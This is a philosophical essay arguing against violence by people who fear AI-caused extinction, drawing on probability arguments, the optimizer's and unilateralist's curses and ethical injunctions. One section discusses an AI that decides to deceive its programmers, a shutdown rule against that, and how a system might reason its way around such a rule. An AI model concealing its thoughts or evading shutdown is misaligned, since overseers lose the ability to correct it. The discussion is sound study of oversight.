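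All of these problems can affect the calculation for a violent plan. An attack that succeeded against one obstacle might be more likely to succeed against the next, and it might do good or harm in ways the plotter never thought of, so the 26% isn't a reliable upper or lower limit. Listing the steps is probably more useful for finding the weakest one than for estimating a probability. In the list above, the beliefs about how other people would react to violence look especially weak, because the plotter has no control over those people and little evidence about what they would do.

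Yudkowsky would also be inconsistent if he relied heavily on this multiplication, because he objects when critics of his extinction forecast break it into stages and multiply their probabilities to get a low figure. If those critics have to allow for connections between the stages and for routes they have missed, so does anyone who uses the method to argue against violence.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

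Plotters usually compare several plans and choose the one that seems most likely to work. This introduces an error even if none of their estimates is biased. A plan can rank first because it is good or because they overestimated it, so the chosen plan is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose ten options are all worth nothing. Someone estimates the value of each, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one unit, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between −1 and +1. On average, the option that looks best will seem to be worth 1.54 units. The figure is 0.85 with three options and 1.03 with four. A person who keeps thinking of new violent plans after rejecting the old ones increases this error, since the best-looking of a hundred worthless plans would seem to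 be worth about 2.5 units.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on the options being worthless. By definition, the option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that really is best, and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the option that really is best. That difference averages zero for the option that really is best, because the estimates are unbiased, so it averages zero or more for the option that looks best.

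The optimizer's curse weakens when some options are much better than others, because errors are then less likely to change which option looks best. The original paper overstated how quickly this happens. In a *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported an error in their simulation that a reader had pointed out. For three options whose true values were one unit apart, the average overestimate was 0.54, not the 0.22 they had printed. Their general conclusion survived, but even a careful paper about why estimates disappoint people had understated this figure by more than half.

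To correct for the curse, Smith and Winkler recommend mixing each estimate with what one would have guessed before doing the analysis. In the simplest version, the weight on the new estimate is

1 / (1 + (typical error ÷ typical true difference between options)²).

If the errors are three times as large as the real differences, the estimate gets a weight of one tenth and the earlier guess gets nine tenths. Suppose a plan seems to save 800,000 expected lives. If the earlier guess was that such attacks have no effect, the corrected figure is 80,000. If the earlier guess was a loss of 100,000 expected lives, the corrected figure is a loss of 10,000. Ben-Haim notes that it is difficult to know what probabilities to start from. Still, the formula shows why a plan with little evidence behind it needs a bigger reduction than a familiar one. People know far more about what lobbying achieves than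 about what an attack on an AI company would achieve, so the attack is more likely to look best by mistake.

The ten-option example also assumes that the errors are independent. Violent plans are likely to share assumptions, for instance that delaying one company would delay the whole industry. Shared errors make the selection effect among those plans smaller, but if the assumption is wrong, the plotter still overrates every one of them compared with doing something lawful.

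### Which past cases to count

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that violence is right in one case out of 10,000, and there is no agreed way to choose that figure. Yudkowsky himself discusses a case in which violence may have been right. During the Second World War, saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, which was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, and eighteen people died. A watchman who found the saboteurs on board let them stay because they said they were escaping the Gestapo, and they didn't warn him. Yudkowsky writes that he can't say a word against what they did, but adds that Germany very likely wouldn't have built the bomb anyway.

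Suppose someone counts only acts of resistance to the Nazis, and thinks that one in ten of the acts people considered was right. With the same 90% recognition rate and 1% false-alarm rate, a conclusion in favour of violence would then be correct 91% of the time. If he instead counts every occasion on which a private citizen in a peaceful democracy has thought of killing for a cause, even one in 10,000 might be too high. The choice of cases can therefore reverse the result, and people who disagree about violence will often disagree about which cases to count.

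The democratic cases seem closer to an attack over AI. The saboteurs acted against an occupying army in a war, when ordinary politics had stopped, whereas opponents of AI companies can still campaign, sue and vote. A plotter who rejects all the past cases because no earlier cause involved the extinction of humanity would have no base rate, rather than a favourable one. He also can't assume that his false-alarm rate is low in a kind of situation nobody has faced before. Many people who were wrong about violence presumably also thought that their situation was unlike any other.

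The numbers are useful even when people disagree about them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risk from AI with the warnings given before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster by engineers who had no large set of past launches from which to calculate a probability. It argues that people who have to make a choice must work with rough estimates, since doing nothing is a choice too. That applies to the plotter and to anyone who tells him to stop. The plotter can use the calculation to see which numbers he has to believe in order to think he is right, although it can't prove him wrong.

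### When the stakes are enormous

A plotter might accept the 1% and still want to go ahead. He could say that a 1% chance of saving humanity is worth more than anything else he will ever do. If a correct attack lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million expected lives, and 1% of that is still 800,000.

This leaves out the other 99%. Let r be the average number of percentage points by which a mistaken attack raises the risk of extinction. The expected change in the risk is

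(0.99 × r) − (0.01 × 1) percentage points.

The attack makes extinction more likely overall if r is greater than about 0.0101, that is, if a mistaken attack does more than about a hundredth as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is this low because the attack has a 99% chance of being mistaken.

Raising the stakes doesn't change this limit. If the plotter counts trillions of people who might live in the future, he multiplies the gain from a correct attack and the loss from a mistaken one by the same factor. He can raise the limit only with better reasons to think that he is right. At an 8% chance of being right, the attack does net harm if mistaken attacks raise the risk by more than about 0.09 points on average. At 50%, the limit is one point.

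The reply assumes that mistaken attacks make extinction more likely on average. If they achieved nothing, r would be zero and the plotter's sum would still favour the attack, by 800,000 expected lives minus the people it killed. It is easy to imagine how an attack could raise the risk by 0.01 points. Companies might become more secretive, or politicians might stop listening to anyone who warned about AI. But nobody can measure a change that small, and some failed attacks might lower the risk slightly. Whether r is above the limit depends on evidence about what violence achieves, so the injunction relies partly on the efficacy argument.

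The limit also depends on how much good a correct attack would do. If it lowered the risk by 20 points, r would have to be above about 0.2. A plotter who goes to prison also gives up any research or campaigning he would otherwise have spent years on. If that work had a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one point, it would be worth as much as the attack even with r at zero, and it wouldn't involve killing anyone.

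Philosophers call a more extreme version of the plotter's reasoning Pascal's mugging. In the usual story, a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile. A similar worry applies to *Probing the Improbable*, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

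Unlike the pencil, an attack on an AI company could plausibly affect the risk, but it could either raise the risk or lower it. If a person has only a vague idea of which effect is stronger, the two nearly cancel in his estimate, and the deaths he would cause are much more certain than either effect.

### Whether the same doubt lowers the risk from AI

The argument that AI will kill everyone is also long, alarming and hard to test. A critic can reasonably ask why people who distrust an argument for violence don't distrust their forecast of extinction in the same way.

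To some extent they should. Ord and colleagues concentrate on estimates that are very low, where doubt about the argument pushes the probability up, but they note that it pushes very high estimates down. Suppose someone's argument makes extinction 95% likely, and he gives the argument a 60% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, he falls back on 5%, the median answer in most versions of the researchers' survey question. His estimate should then be

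0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59%.

The same method raises the estimate of someone who is very confident that AI is safe. If his argument puts the risk at one in a million and has a 90% chance of being sound, and he uses the same 5% if it is unsound, his estimate becomes about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the argument's figure.

The critic may say that 5% is far too high a starting point, because people have predicted the end of the world many times and it hasn't happened. This is the rare-disease problem again, and it's a fair reason to be suspicious of such predictions. But the record is partly misleading. As with the accelerator, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so survivors would see only failed predictions, whatever the true risk had been. The people who gave a date and were wrong are still evidence that such predictions have a high false-alarm rate.

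A lower estimate of the risk has different consequences for caution than for violence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* rests on the principle that even a modest probability of a large enough disaster is a good reason to be careful. It says Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. A person who cut his estimate from 95% to 59%, or even to 5%, would still have good reason to support safety tests, research and regulation. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, these measures would have wasted money and delayed products, a loss that might be considerable but would fall well short of a catastrophe.

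The case for an attack works only if the danger is real and the other beliefs are true. If the five other beliefs in the earlier list each have an 80% chance of being true, lowering the probability of the danger from 95% to 59% cuts the probability of the whole list from 31% to 19%. If the probability of the danger is 5%, the probability of the whole list is under 2%. An attack also can't reduce the risk by more than its total, so a plotter who comes to think that extinction is only 0.5% likely can no longer claim that his plan would reduce the risk by a full percentage point.

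## Why the rule is kept even when the calculation is redone

A consequentialist could object that someone who knows that people are biased in favour of breaking rules, and that long arguments hide mistakes, can allow for both and redo the calculation. He lowers his estimate of the benefit of his bank robbery and raises his estimate of the chance of disaster, and if the robbery still comes out ahead, he robs the bank. A rule that stops him even then seems to waste what he has learned. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself in *Ethical Injunctions*, and his answers there and in neighbouring essays vary a good deal in strength.

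### Corrections of unknown size

His shortest answer is "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" A person who distrusts his estimate of a plan has to decide how much to distrust it, and he decides with the same brain that made the estimate, while he still wants the plan to go ahead.

Suppose a plotter calculates that his plan would save 1,000 lives and cause 200 deaths in expectation. He knows that people in his position exaggerate benefits, so he halves the benefit to 500, and the plan still looks good. If people in his position really exaggerate tenfold, the plan saves 100 lives and causes 200 deaths. The plan looks good under any correction smaller than a factor of five, and he picks the factor. He can get this wrong without cheating, just by finding "two or three times" a little more plausible than "ten times", and since nobody has measured the right figure, he has no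 evidence to correct him.

Corrections work well when people know the size of the error. A builder whose jobs have always cost 30% more than he quoted can add 30% to his next quote. Someone planning a drastic act has no such record, because hardly anyone makes this kind of decision twice, and it's hard to see how he could build a good record without doing wrong. Yudkowsky's answer would be weaker against an institution that often makes similar decisions and checks how they turned out.

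Knowing about one bias can make a person worse off. *The Dangers of a Little Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example based on Pascal's mugging. A person who tends to take the mugger's absurd promise too seriously would do well to ignore all very small probabilities. Ignoring them is also a mistake, since some rest on good evidence, but it cancels the first one. If he learned only that small probabilities matter, he would hand over his wallet. A plain refusal to kill may similarly make up for errors that a person doesn't know he has. If he reads about two of his biases, corrects for those and drops the refusal, he loses its protection against his other errors.

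Yudkowsky is harshest in mocking readers who think his essays have qualified them to do without the rules. He says that people who really understand the reasons behind ethics still follow the rules, and now know why. This claim is hard to refute, because anyone who learns the reasons and then wants an exception has, by his test, failed to understand them.

People had urged him to lie about when superhuman AI would arrive, in order to win supporters. None of them mentioned that one lie needs others to protect it, that they might be biased, or that the plan could go wrong in ways they hadn't thought of. His complaint about leniency suggests a fairer test. Someone who has honestly redone a calculation should have found new costs as well as new reasons to permit the act. If their second version is just the first with a small discount for bias, they probably haven't redone it.

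### Black-swan bets

Yudkowsky's other reason for an injunction is that some kinds of act are black-swan bets. Suppose an act does one unit of good 999 times in 1,000 and 2,000 units of harm the other time. On average it does about one unit of net harm, but someone who has done it a hundred times has a 90% chance of having seen only good results.

He can try to redo the calculation to allow for disaster. If he puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the act seems to gain 0.8 units on average. At the true figure of 1 in 1,000, it loses 1 unit on average. He can hardly use his hundred successes to choose between the two figures, because a run that long is likely under both (99% at 1 in 10,000 and 90% at 1 in 1,000). He would also have to guess the size of a loss he has never imagined.

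The main example in *Ethical Injunctions* is self-deception. A comforting false belief may help someone for years, until she finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor. Yudkowsky considers self-deception worse than lying to others, because a liar knows the truth and can guess what might go wrong.

Both restraint and violence can have unforeseen effects, so the argument for the injunction is incomplete without a reason to expect worse ones from violence. This gap matters for AI because someone who expects extinction thinks the AI companies are themselves making a black-swan bet, with useful products now and a catastrophe later. Obeying the law while the companies continue may look to that person like the riskier choice. The best reason to expect worse surprises from violence is probably that an attack, unlike another letter to a legislator, provokes strong reactions from many other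 people, which nobody can predict well.

Yudkowsky appeals to history for such a reason, but his evidence is weak. In an essay published the day before, he wrote that there must have been a king who took power by lies and assassination and then ruled wisely, but that he couldn't name one offhand. Readers suggested the Roman emperors Augustus and Claudius, Cyrus of Persia and the American revolutionaries. One added that people remember Mao more easily than revolutionaries who governed quietly, and that nobody notices the massacres a coup prevented. Neither a handful of successes nor Yudkowsky's difficulty in thinking of one shows how often such attempts fail. Most of the examples also had soldiers or a popular movement behind them, which a lone plotter lacks.

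He offers his own career as better evidence. He once believed that a superintelligent AI would automatically do what was right, if there was such a thing as right. He was wrong, but he had been open about his doubts and had promised nobody results, so he could tell his supporters what had changed his mind. If he had claimed certainty to attract more of them, he would have had no honest way to explain the change. His rules didn't prevent the mistake, but they let him recover from it. Readers wondered whether he was crediting his ethics for good luck, and he admitted that he might be imagining the effect.

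Anyone whose model of the world may be wrong has reason to prefer acts they can take back. They can withdraw a bad petition or correct a mistaken article, but they can't undo a killing.

### Deciding before the temptation

Yudkowsky also says that people shouldn't wait until they are really tempted before asking whether they are wiser than their ethics. He had explained why seven years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal for designing benevolent machines, using the example of catching a flight. A traveller who decides in advance how much time to allow for traffic usually arrives in time. If he recalculates when he wants five more minutes with his email, he is likely to miss the plane, because the new estimate reflects that wish rather than any new information about the traffic.

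The same work discusses a dieter who eats a 50-calorie cookie "just once" on a hundred occasions, which adds up to 5,000 calories. Yudkowsky notes that a perfect reasoner would give the same answer for one cookie as for a hundred, because one brings a hundredth of the harm and a hundredth of the pleasure. People often answer the two questions differently, so at least one answer must be wrong. The answer they give with the cookie in front of them is more suspect, since they learn nothing about its calories from being near it.

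The injunction lets a plotter revise his forecast of the danger from AI, but limits what he may do about it. He may object that his case is different because he swore off violence when AI systems could barely write a paragraph, and he has since seen them become far more capable. He is more afraid now, but he also has more evidence. That would be a good objection to a rule against revising his forecast. But learning that a system is more capable gives him little evidence about whether an attack would help.

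Deciding in advance works only if the decision lasts, and Yudkowsky claimed that a commitment loses at least half its psychological strength once a person can imagine circumstances that would cancel it. He gave no source for the figure. A reader in the 2012 discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?* similarly didn't want to add "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise, because the clause would make oaths too weak.

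### The machine that shuts itself down

*Ethical Injunctions* begins with a design problem in AI. Programmers are building a self-modifying system whose goals are still incomplete, and the system concludes that it ought to deceive them. They would suspect a mistake in its goals, since a system with the right goals would seldom want to deceive the people trying to complete it.

Yudkowsky's solution is for the system to accept beforehand a rule that it will shut down in an orderly way if it ever decides that fooling its programmers is right. While the system still works properly, it can understand that a later version of itself that reached this decision would probably have malfunctioned. It can also predict that the malfunctioning version would calculate that it shouldn't shut down. The shutdown therefore has to happen automatically, without a fresh calculation.

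The idea comes from the 2001 work, which defined ethical injunctions in much the same way, as rules with no conditions for breaking them. Its example was that an AI should never try to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers. The safeguard at that time was for the AI to write a readable account of its thinking to storage it couldn't alter, so that any intention to hide something would be recorded before the AI had hidden anything.

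Yudkowsky's comparison of several possible safeguards is a better answer to the recalculation objection than anything in the later essay. The ideal safeguard would block only unjustified concealment. One that blocked all concealment would be worse, because it would also stop the rare justified case, but he thought it was still better than none. A safeguard that blocked only concealment that the future AI itself considered unjustified would be weaker, because the main danger is that the future AI will misjudge exactly this. An AI that sets out to hide something will usually think it has good reason, so such a safeguard would stop very little. A person who resolves never to commit murder "unless I have corrected for my biases and it is still right" has given himself the same kind of safeguard.

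He admitted that the programmers might be wrong and about to damage a good system, in which case the AI would be right to hide from them. But the AI's reasoning could look the same from the inside whether the error was its own or the programmers', so it would have to judge by which error was more common and which did more harm. He thought a faulty AI was both more likely and more dangerous than faulty programmers.

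He allowed machines one exception that he would not have allowed people. He thought an AI could probably keep a clause releasing it from the rule once its intelligence was well above human level, because it would not be tempted to overrate itself. People commonly make that mistake when they think they are too altruistic for power to corrupt them. But he was guessing about systems that nobody had built. Present systems learn largely from human writing and may have picked up the habit of overrating themselves.

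In 2008 he still lacked the mathematics for the shutdown rule and called it only a dream. Readers raised practical problems. One asked what would stop the system from reasoning about the rule before the shutdown began. Another said that nobody should rely on corrupted software to switch itself off properly, and that someone should pull the plug. A third thought that a clever system would find a way around the rule, as people do. This reader had heard shoplifters argue that taking goods from a shop that exploits its workers isn't theft, because the shop never rightfully owned them.

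Yudkowsky answered that the forbidden intention is much simpler to describe than the faulty goals behind it, so the system could detect the intention without finding the fault. This seems to apply to people too. "I am planning to kill someone" is easier to recognise than the bad step in a long argument for doing it. This also suggests that an injunction should name the forbidden act plainly. A plotter can persuade himself that an attack is self-defence, so a rule against killing people is harder for him to evade than a rule against "unjustified violence".

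People have no automatic shutdown. The nearest thing to one may be the feeling that an act is out of the question. Yudkowsky thinks this feeling serves to override a temptation rather than weigh against it, and he suggests that it evolved because our ancestors underestimated their chances of being caught. A reader raised the recalculation objection again by asking why evolution hadn't just raised the estimate. Yudkowsky replied that a new feeling probably evolves more easily than a correction to a belief. Another reader was fairly sure he had never had such a feeling, and people like him would have to rely on a deliberate rule.

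The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models contains much the same instruction. Anthropic lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should stay firm when it meets a compelling argument for crossing one of these lines, even an argument of its own, though it may grant that the argument is interesting. More generally, if Claude's moral reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder, Claude should take this as a strong signal that the reasoning has gone wrong. Anthropic accepts that a fixed line may be mistaken in a particular case but wants Claude to keep to it anyway.

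### Rules that other people rely on

One reader of *Ethical Injunctions* suggested that a person needs an unbreakable prohibition because it is bad to lack one, even if breaking it would sometimes be right, and that the risk of error wasn't the real issue. Yudkowsky asked how that differed from the risk of being mistaken. An example he used in a follow-up essay shows the difference.

Yudkowsky thinks a Catholic priest should not report a serial killer who confesses and says he plans to kill again. The killer came only because he knew that priests never break the seal of the confessional, and his visit gives the priest a chance to talk him out of killing again. If priests made an exception for murderers, murderers would stay away, and the exception would save nobody. A priest with perfect judgement would face the same problem, so this reason for keeping a rule doesn't depend on bias.

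Society doesn't always choose the strict rule. A reader pointed out that psychiatrists may have a legal duty to break confidentiality when they believe a patient is going to kill someone. Lawmakers presumably thought that these warnings would save more people than psychiatrists could have saved by keeping confidentiality absolute so that more patients would confess. The case for an absolute rule depends on how many people change their behavior because they can count on it.

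Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to honesty. If others can tell that a person would lie to save the world, they have no reason to believe him when he says the world is at stake. This is a problem for people who warn about AI, because they often make that claim. A similar argument covers violence. Officials and company staff can safely meet campaigners only if those campaigners would never attack them, however great they thought the danger was. A lone plotter with no such relationships to lose has less reason to care, though he would make others suspicious of campaigners who have them.

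### Earlier versions in philosophy

Philosophers had worked out much of this before anyone applied it to AI, and G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) is the closest match. Moore was a consequentialist, and he accepted that breaking even a very useful rule must sometimes be best. But he argued that nobody can know which cases those are, so nobody should ever break it. He observed that a strong desire for what a person would gain usually biases their judgement, and that a justified breach encourages other people to commit unjustified ones. He limited the argument to rules that are useful and that most people already follow, so it covers the rule against murder but not a new rule that a small movement had invented for itself.

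R. M. Hare's archangel is part of the two-level theory of moral thinking he set out in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the critical level, people choose principles by their consequences, preferably at leisure and with good information. At the intuitive level, they live by those principles and feel guilty when they break them, even when breaking them was best. Hare thought a good upbringing should produce such feelings, since a person who could switch them off would probably do so under pressure. But he let people return to the critical level when principles conflict or a case is very unusual, and someone planning a drastic act to prevent human extinction will say that no case is more unusual. Hare would reply that people are very good at finding reasons to exempt themselves from a principle.

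Bernard Williams doubted that one person could keep the two levels apart. Someone who regards his horror of killing as a useful device has already distanced himself from it, and may find that it no longer moves him. Yudkowsky's injunction raises the same worry, because he explains why people should treat a rule as unbreakable, and some may conclude from the explanation that it is only a precaution.

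In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton applied the consequentialist test to a person's character instead of to each act. He describes a man who travels to see his wife out of love, without calculating, when the fare could have done more good as a donation to charity. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist if he would change his way of life if he found that it made the world worse. People with strong attachments may do more good over a lifetime than people who check every act, even though the attachments sometimes lead them to do less than the best. On this view, a person can accept that one murder might do good and still be unwilling to become someone who would commit it.

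Joseph Raz explained how a reason can defeat a calculation without being part of it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he describes Ann, who is exhausted after a long and upsetting day when a friend offers her a complicated investment. The offer expires at midnight. She turns it down because she can't trust her judgement that evening, although she has no view about whether the investment is good. Raz calls her tiredness an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A higher return wouldn't change her answer, because she doubts that she can judge returns at all. Under an injunction, raising the number of lives a plotter expects to save from 800,000 to 80 million makes no difference for the same reason. People who favour drastic acts often claim a deadline like Ann's, saying that there is no time left to think.

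### The charge of rule worship

J. J. C. Smart attacked this approach in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Smart considers a rule that gives the best result in 99% of cases. He agrees that a person should follow it when he lacks the time or the impartiality to work out the consequences. But if the person has worked them out, has perfect faith in his own impartiality and knows that breaking the rule will prevent some misery, Smart thinks it would be monstrous to keep it, and calls doing so "superstitious rule-worship".

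Moore and Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. Smart's example assumes knowledge and impartiality, and they deny that a person planning a murder has either. They disagree with Smart mainly about how often real people meet his conditions. Yudkowsky's exemption for reliable, uncorrupted AIs shows that he would side with Smart if people met those conditions.

A more difficult version of the charge is that a careful consequentialist needs only a strong rule of thumb, such as requiring a million expected lives saved to justify a murder. This would rule out almost every murder in history and leave room for a real emergency. In arguments about extinction, however, the threshold is too easy to meet. A plotter who claims to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point can count eight million expected lives saved, and if he includes future generations he can pass any threshold. A rule that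 large numbers can outweigh therefore gives no protection against the arguments the injunction is meant for, in which the numbers have no upper limit.

Smart could fairly answer that if a true exception ever arose, the people who kept the rule would let the catastrophe happen. Defenders have to accept that possibility. They can say that the alternative is worse, since a community that allows its members to kill when the numbers are large enough will get killings from everyone who miscalculates. But that is a claim about how people behave, and in a true exception keeping the rule would still do more harm than breaking it.

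### Which rules deserve protection

If people shouldn't trust arguments against certain rules, someone has to choose the rules. An early commenter on *Ethical Injunctions* warned that a person's upbringing may well have taught him that "Never question our noble leader" is one of them. The same commenter recalled that many Christians have been told not to think they are clever enough to find evidence against God's plan. Another added that most people do something very like the AI's shutdown when they hear an argument against their religion.

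The reasons for ethical injunctions don't, by themselves, separate good rules from bad ones. The same reasons can be used to defend a religious rule against doubt. A believer can be told that his mind is corrupt, that doubt risks an unlikely but eternal loss, and that the moment of temptation is a bad time to think.

"Never murder" forbids an act but leaves people free to argue publicly about the rule, whereas "never question the leader" forbids the thinking that might reveal a mistake in it. Yudkowsky's other main injunction, against deceiving oneself, would directly rule out a ban on questioning the leader. A plotter who keeps the injunction against violence can still say that AI will kill everyone, and even that violence would be justified in theory.

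The case for keeping a rule also depends on who gains from it. Another of Yudkowsky's readers observed that the morals people learn are a mixture of generally useful rules, rules that mostly help those in charge, and plain mistakes. If power biases people in their own favour, rulers are bad judges of a rule against questioning rulers, so the theory of corrupted hardware counts against that rule. Almost everyone gains from a rule against murder, including people who otherwise disagree. The case for a rule against all lawbreaking is less clear, because governments write the laws and such a rule would have stopped many peaceful protesters whom people now admire.

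One reader proposed that historians list people who had a large effect on events, note which rules they kept and see which rules led to good results. He tried this on Socrates, who accepted execution on principle and made his ideas famous, and on Aristotle, who fled Athens in a similar situation and died about a year later. Two cases don't settle much, and the reader didn't claim they did. But his proposal would let people reject a rule based on evidence, which a believer in the noble leader couldn't allow.

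The person who chooses the rules has the same faulty brain as the person who later wants to break them. A reader asked whether injunctions just fight bias with bias, and to some extent they do. But a person can choose a rule in advance, when he has nothing to gain from it, and discuss it with people who disagree with him, while a plotter who has to keep his plan secret can do neither. Someone who chooses in advance can also draw on centuries of other people's experience, although Yudkowsky warns that inherited rules have limits.

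### Whether the rule binds in every state of mind

Yudkowsky defends injunctions but does not treat them as absolute. He doesn't know whether he can endorse a rule that would bind a human brain in every possible state of knowledge, because he doesn't think the universe guarantees that following such a rule would always be right. One reason is his wartime case of the Norwegian ferry, which he could not bring himself to condemn. He is more confident about the rule against self-deception, since he knows of nobody who has knowingly faced an exception to it.

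Yudkowsky's rule allows exceptions, but he doesn't say how to recognize them. Someone planning a drastic act who reads the essay carefully can ask whether he is in one of the rare states of mind that the rule doesn't cover, and he will have arguments that he is. In 2001 Yudkowsky had warned that just knowing about an escape clause weakens a commitment. One reader said he would aim never to violate the rule, except when he was supposed to, and even then he still wouldn't. Another reader agreed with this view but said they didn't admit it to themselves. A follower who pretended to himself that the rule had no exceptions would break the injunction against self-deception.

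The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, thought the phrase "even if it is the right thing to do" rested on a confusion. In his view, the defensible claim is that there are some things a person should never do even if he is exceedingly confident that they are right. This wording removes the paradox and leaves fewer ways around the rule, since a plotter can no longer escape it by becoming more confident.

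In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz later distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, which might show where a rule could safely allow exceptions. The sum of thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they add the numbers again. A tiny mistake can be obvious, for example if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total has none. A person could make exceptions when a rule is clearly mistaken without reconsidering it whenever it might be greatly mistaken. Someone who sees a man stabbing a stranger knows without any calculation that it is permissible to use force to stop the attack, and other people present would see the same thing. According to the case for attacking an AI company, following the rule would be an enormous mistake, but people could see such a mistake only by working through the whole argument, and under the injunction the plotter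 should doubt his ability to do that reliably.

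## The unilateralist's curse: when many judge and one acts

Even someone who judges a plan without bias may be the wrong person to carry it out, because others have judged it too. If any one of them could act alone, the plan goes ahead as soon as one person overrates it badly enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises in their model even though everyone wants what is best for all and errs toward caution as often as toward optimism.

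One example of the unilateralist's curse is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two shipped from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. However many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits, Austin's decision alone was enough.

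The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an act has a true value V, which is positive if the act does good overall and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V. Each of N people estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. If V is negative and each person has a chance p of wrongly favouring the act, the chance that at least one of them does so is

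1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge then favours the act only if their error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that ten independent judges all reject it is 0.841¹⁰, or 18%, so the chance that at least one favours it is 82%.

The table gives the chance that at least one person wrongly favours the act.

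| True value of the act | 1 judge | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 74% |

A more harmful act is less likely to appeal to any one person, but in a larger group it can still be just as likely to appeal to someone. As the group grows, the chance of this approaches 100%, unless the act is so harmful that even the largest possible error in judgment couldn't make it look good.

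The group often commits bad acts, and errors in the other direction are too rare to balance this out. If the act is worth +1, each person wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, but the group fails to act only if all ten reject it, and the chance of that is about one in 100 million.

The strength of the curse depends on how large people's errors are compared with the act's true value. For attempts to reduce the risk from AI, the errors are probably large. *Quotes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects warnings that even well-meant safety work may backfire, and expresses doubt that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to say whether a given project does more good than harm. If the typical error is three times the harm of the act, one person wrongly favours it 37% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten people does is 99%.

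### What shared errors change

People who worry about AI read many of the same essays and talk to each other, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from a common source, such as an influential essay, and half is individual, so that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one of ten people favours an act worth −1 is then 54%, compared with 82% if their errors were independent. For an act worth −2 and a hundred people, it is 38% rather than 90%. If everyone made exactly the same error, adding more people wouldn't increase the chance at all.

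Shared errors therefore make it less likely that anyone acts. But when a mistake occurs, many people make it together, so a plotter is more likely to find friends who approve, and their approval is weaker evidence that he is right. Shared errors also make voting less reliable. A majority of five people would wrongly favour an act worth −1 about 3% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 11% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

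### Talking, raising the bar and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that each person who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

People can share what they know before anyone acts. If five people pool their estimates and go by the average, they wrongly favour an act worth −1 about 1% of the time, compared with 58% if each is free to act alone. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes they can't hold one, because they don't know who the others are or because spreading the information is itself the danger. Consulting widely would also expose a plotter.

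He could instead act only if his estimate clears a higher bar. To set the bar, he assumes that his estimate is the highest in the group, since otherwise his decision would make no difference, and works out what the act would then be worth. If the values of possible acts vary as much as the errors do, and average zero, the best bar is 0.54 for two people, 1 for four and about 1.5 for ten. With four people and a bar of 1, the chance that somebody carries out an act worth −1 drops from 50% to 9%. But the group also misses an act worth +1 about 6% of the time, up from almost never.

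*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse does not affect all agents. People who know they are in this situation can adjust for it, even if they can't talk to each other. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives an example in which each person sees a green light if an act seems good and a red light if it seems bad, and the light is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are ten people and the act is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. If everyone who sees green acts, a good act is almost certain to happen, but a bad one happens 94% of the time. If each person acts on a green light only 22% of the time, a good act happens 83% of the time and a bad one 43%. This is the best result they can get if they all follow the same rule and can't communicate. If the act were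 good only once in 10,000 cases, as in the earlier calculation about violence, the best rule would be never to act on a green light.

To make these adjustments, a person must know roughly how many others are judging, how large their errors are and whether they are adjusting too. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

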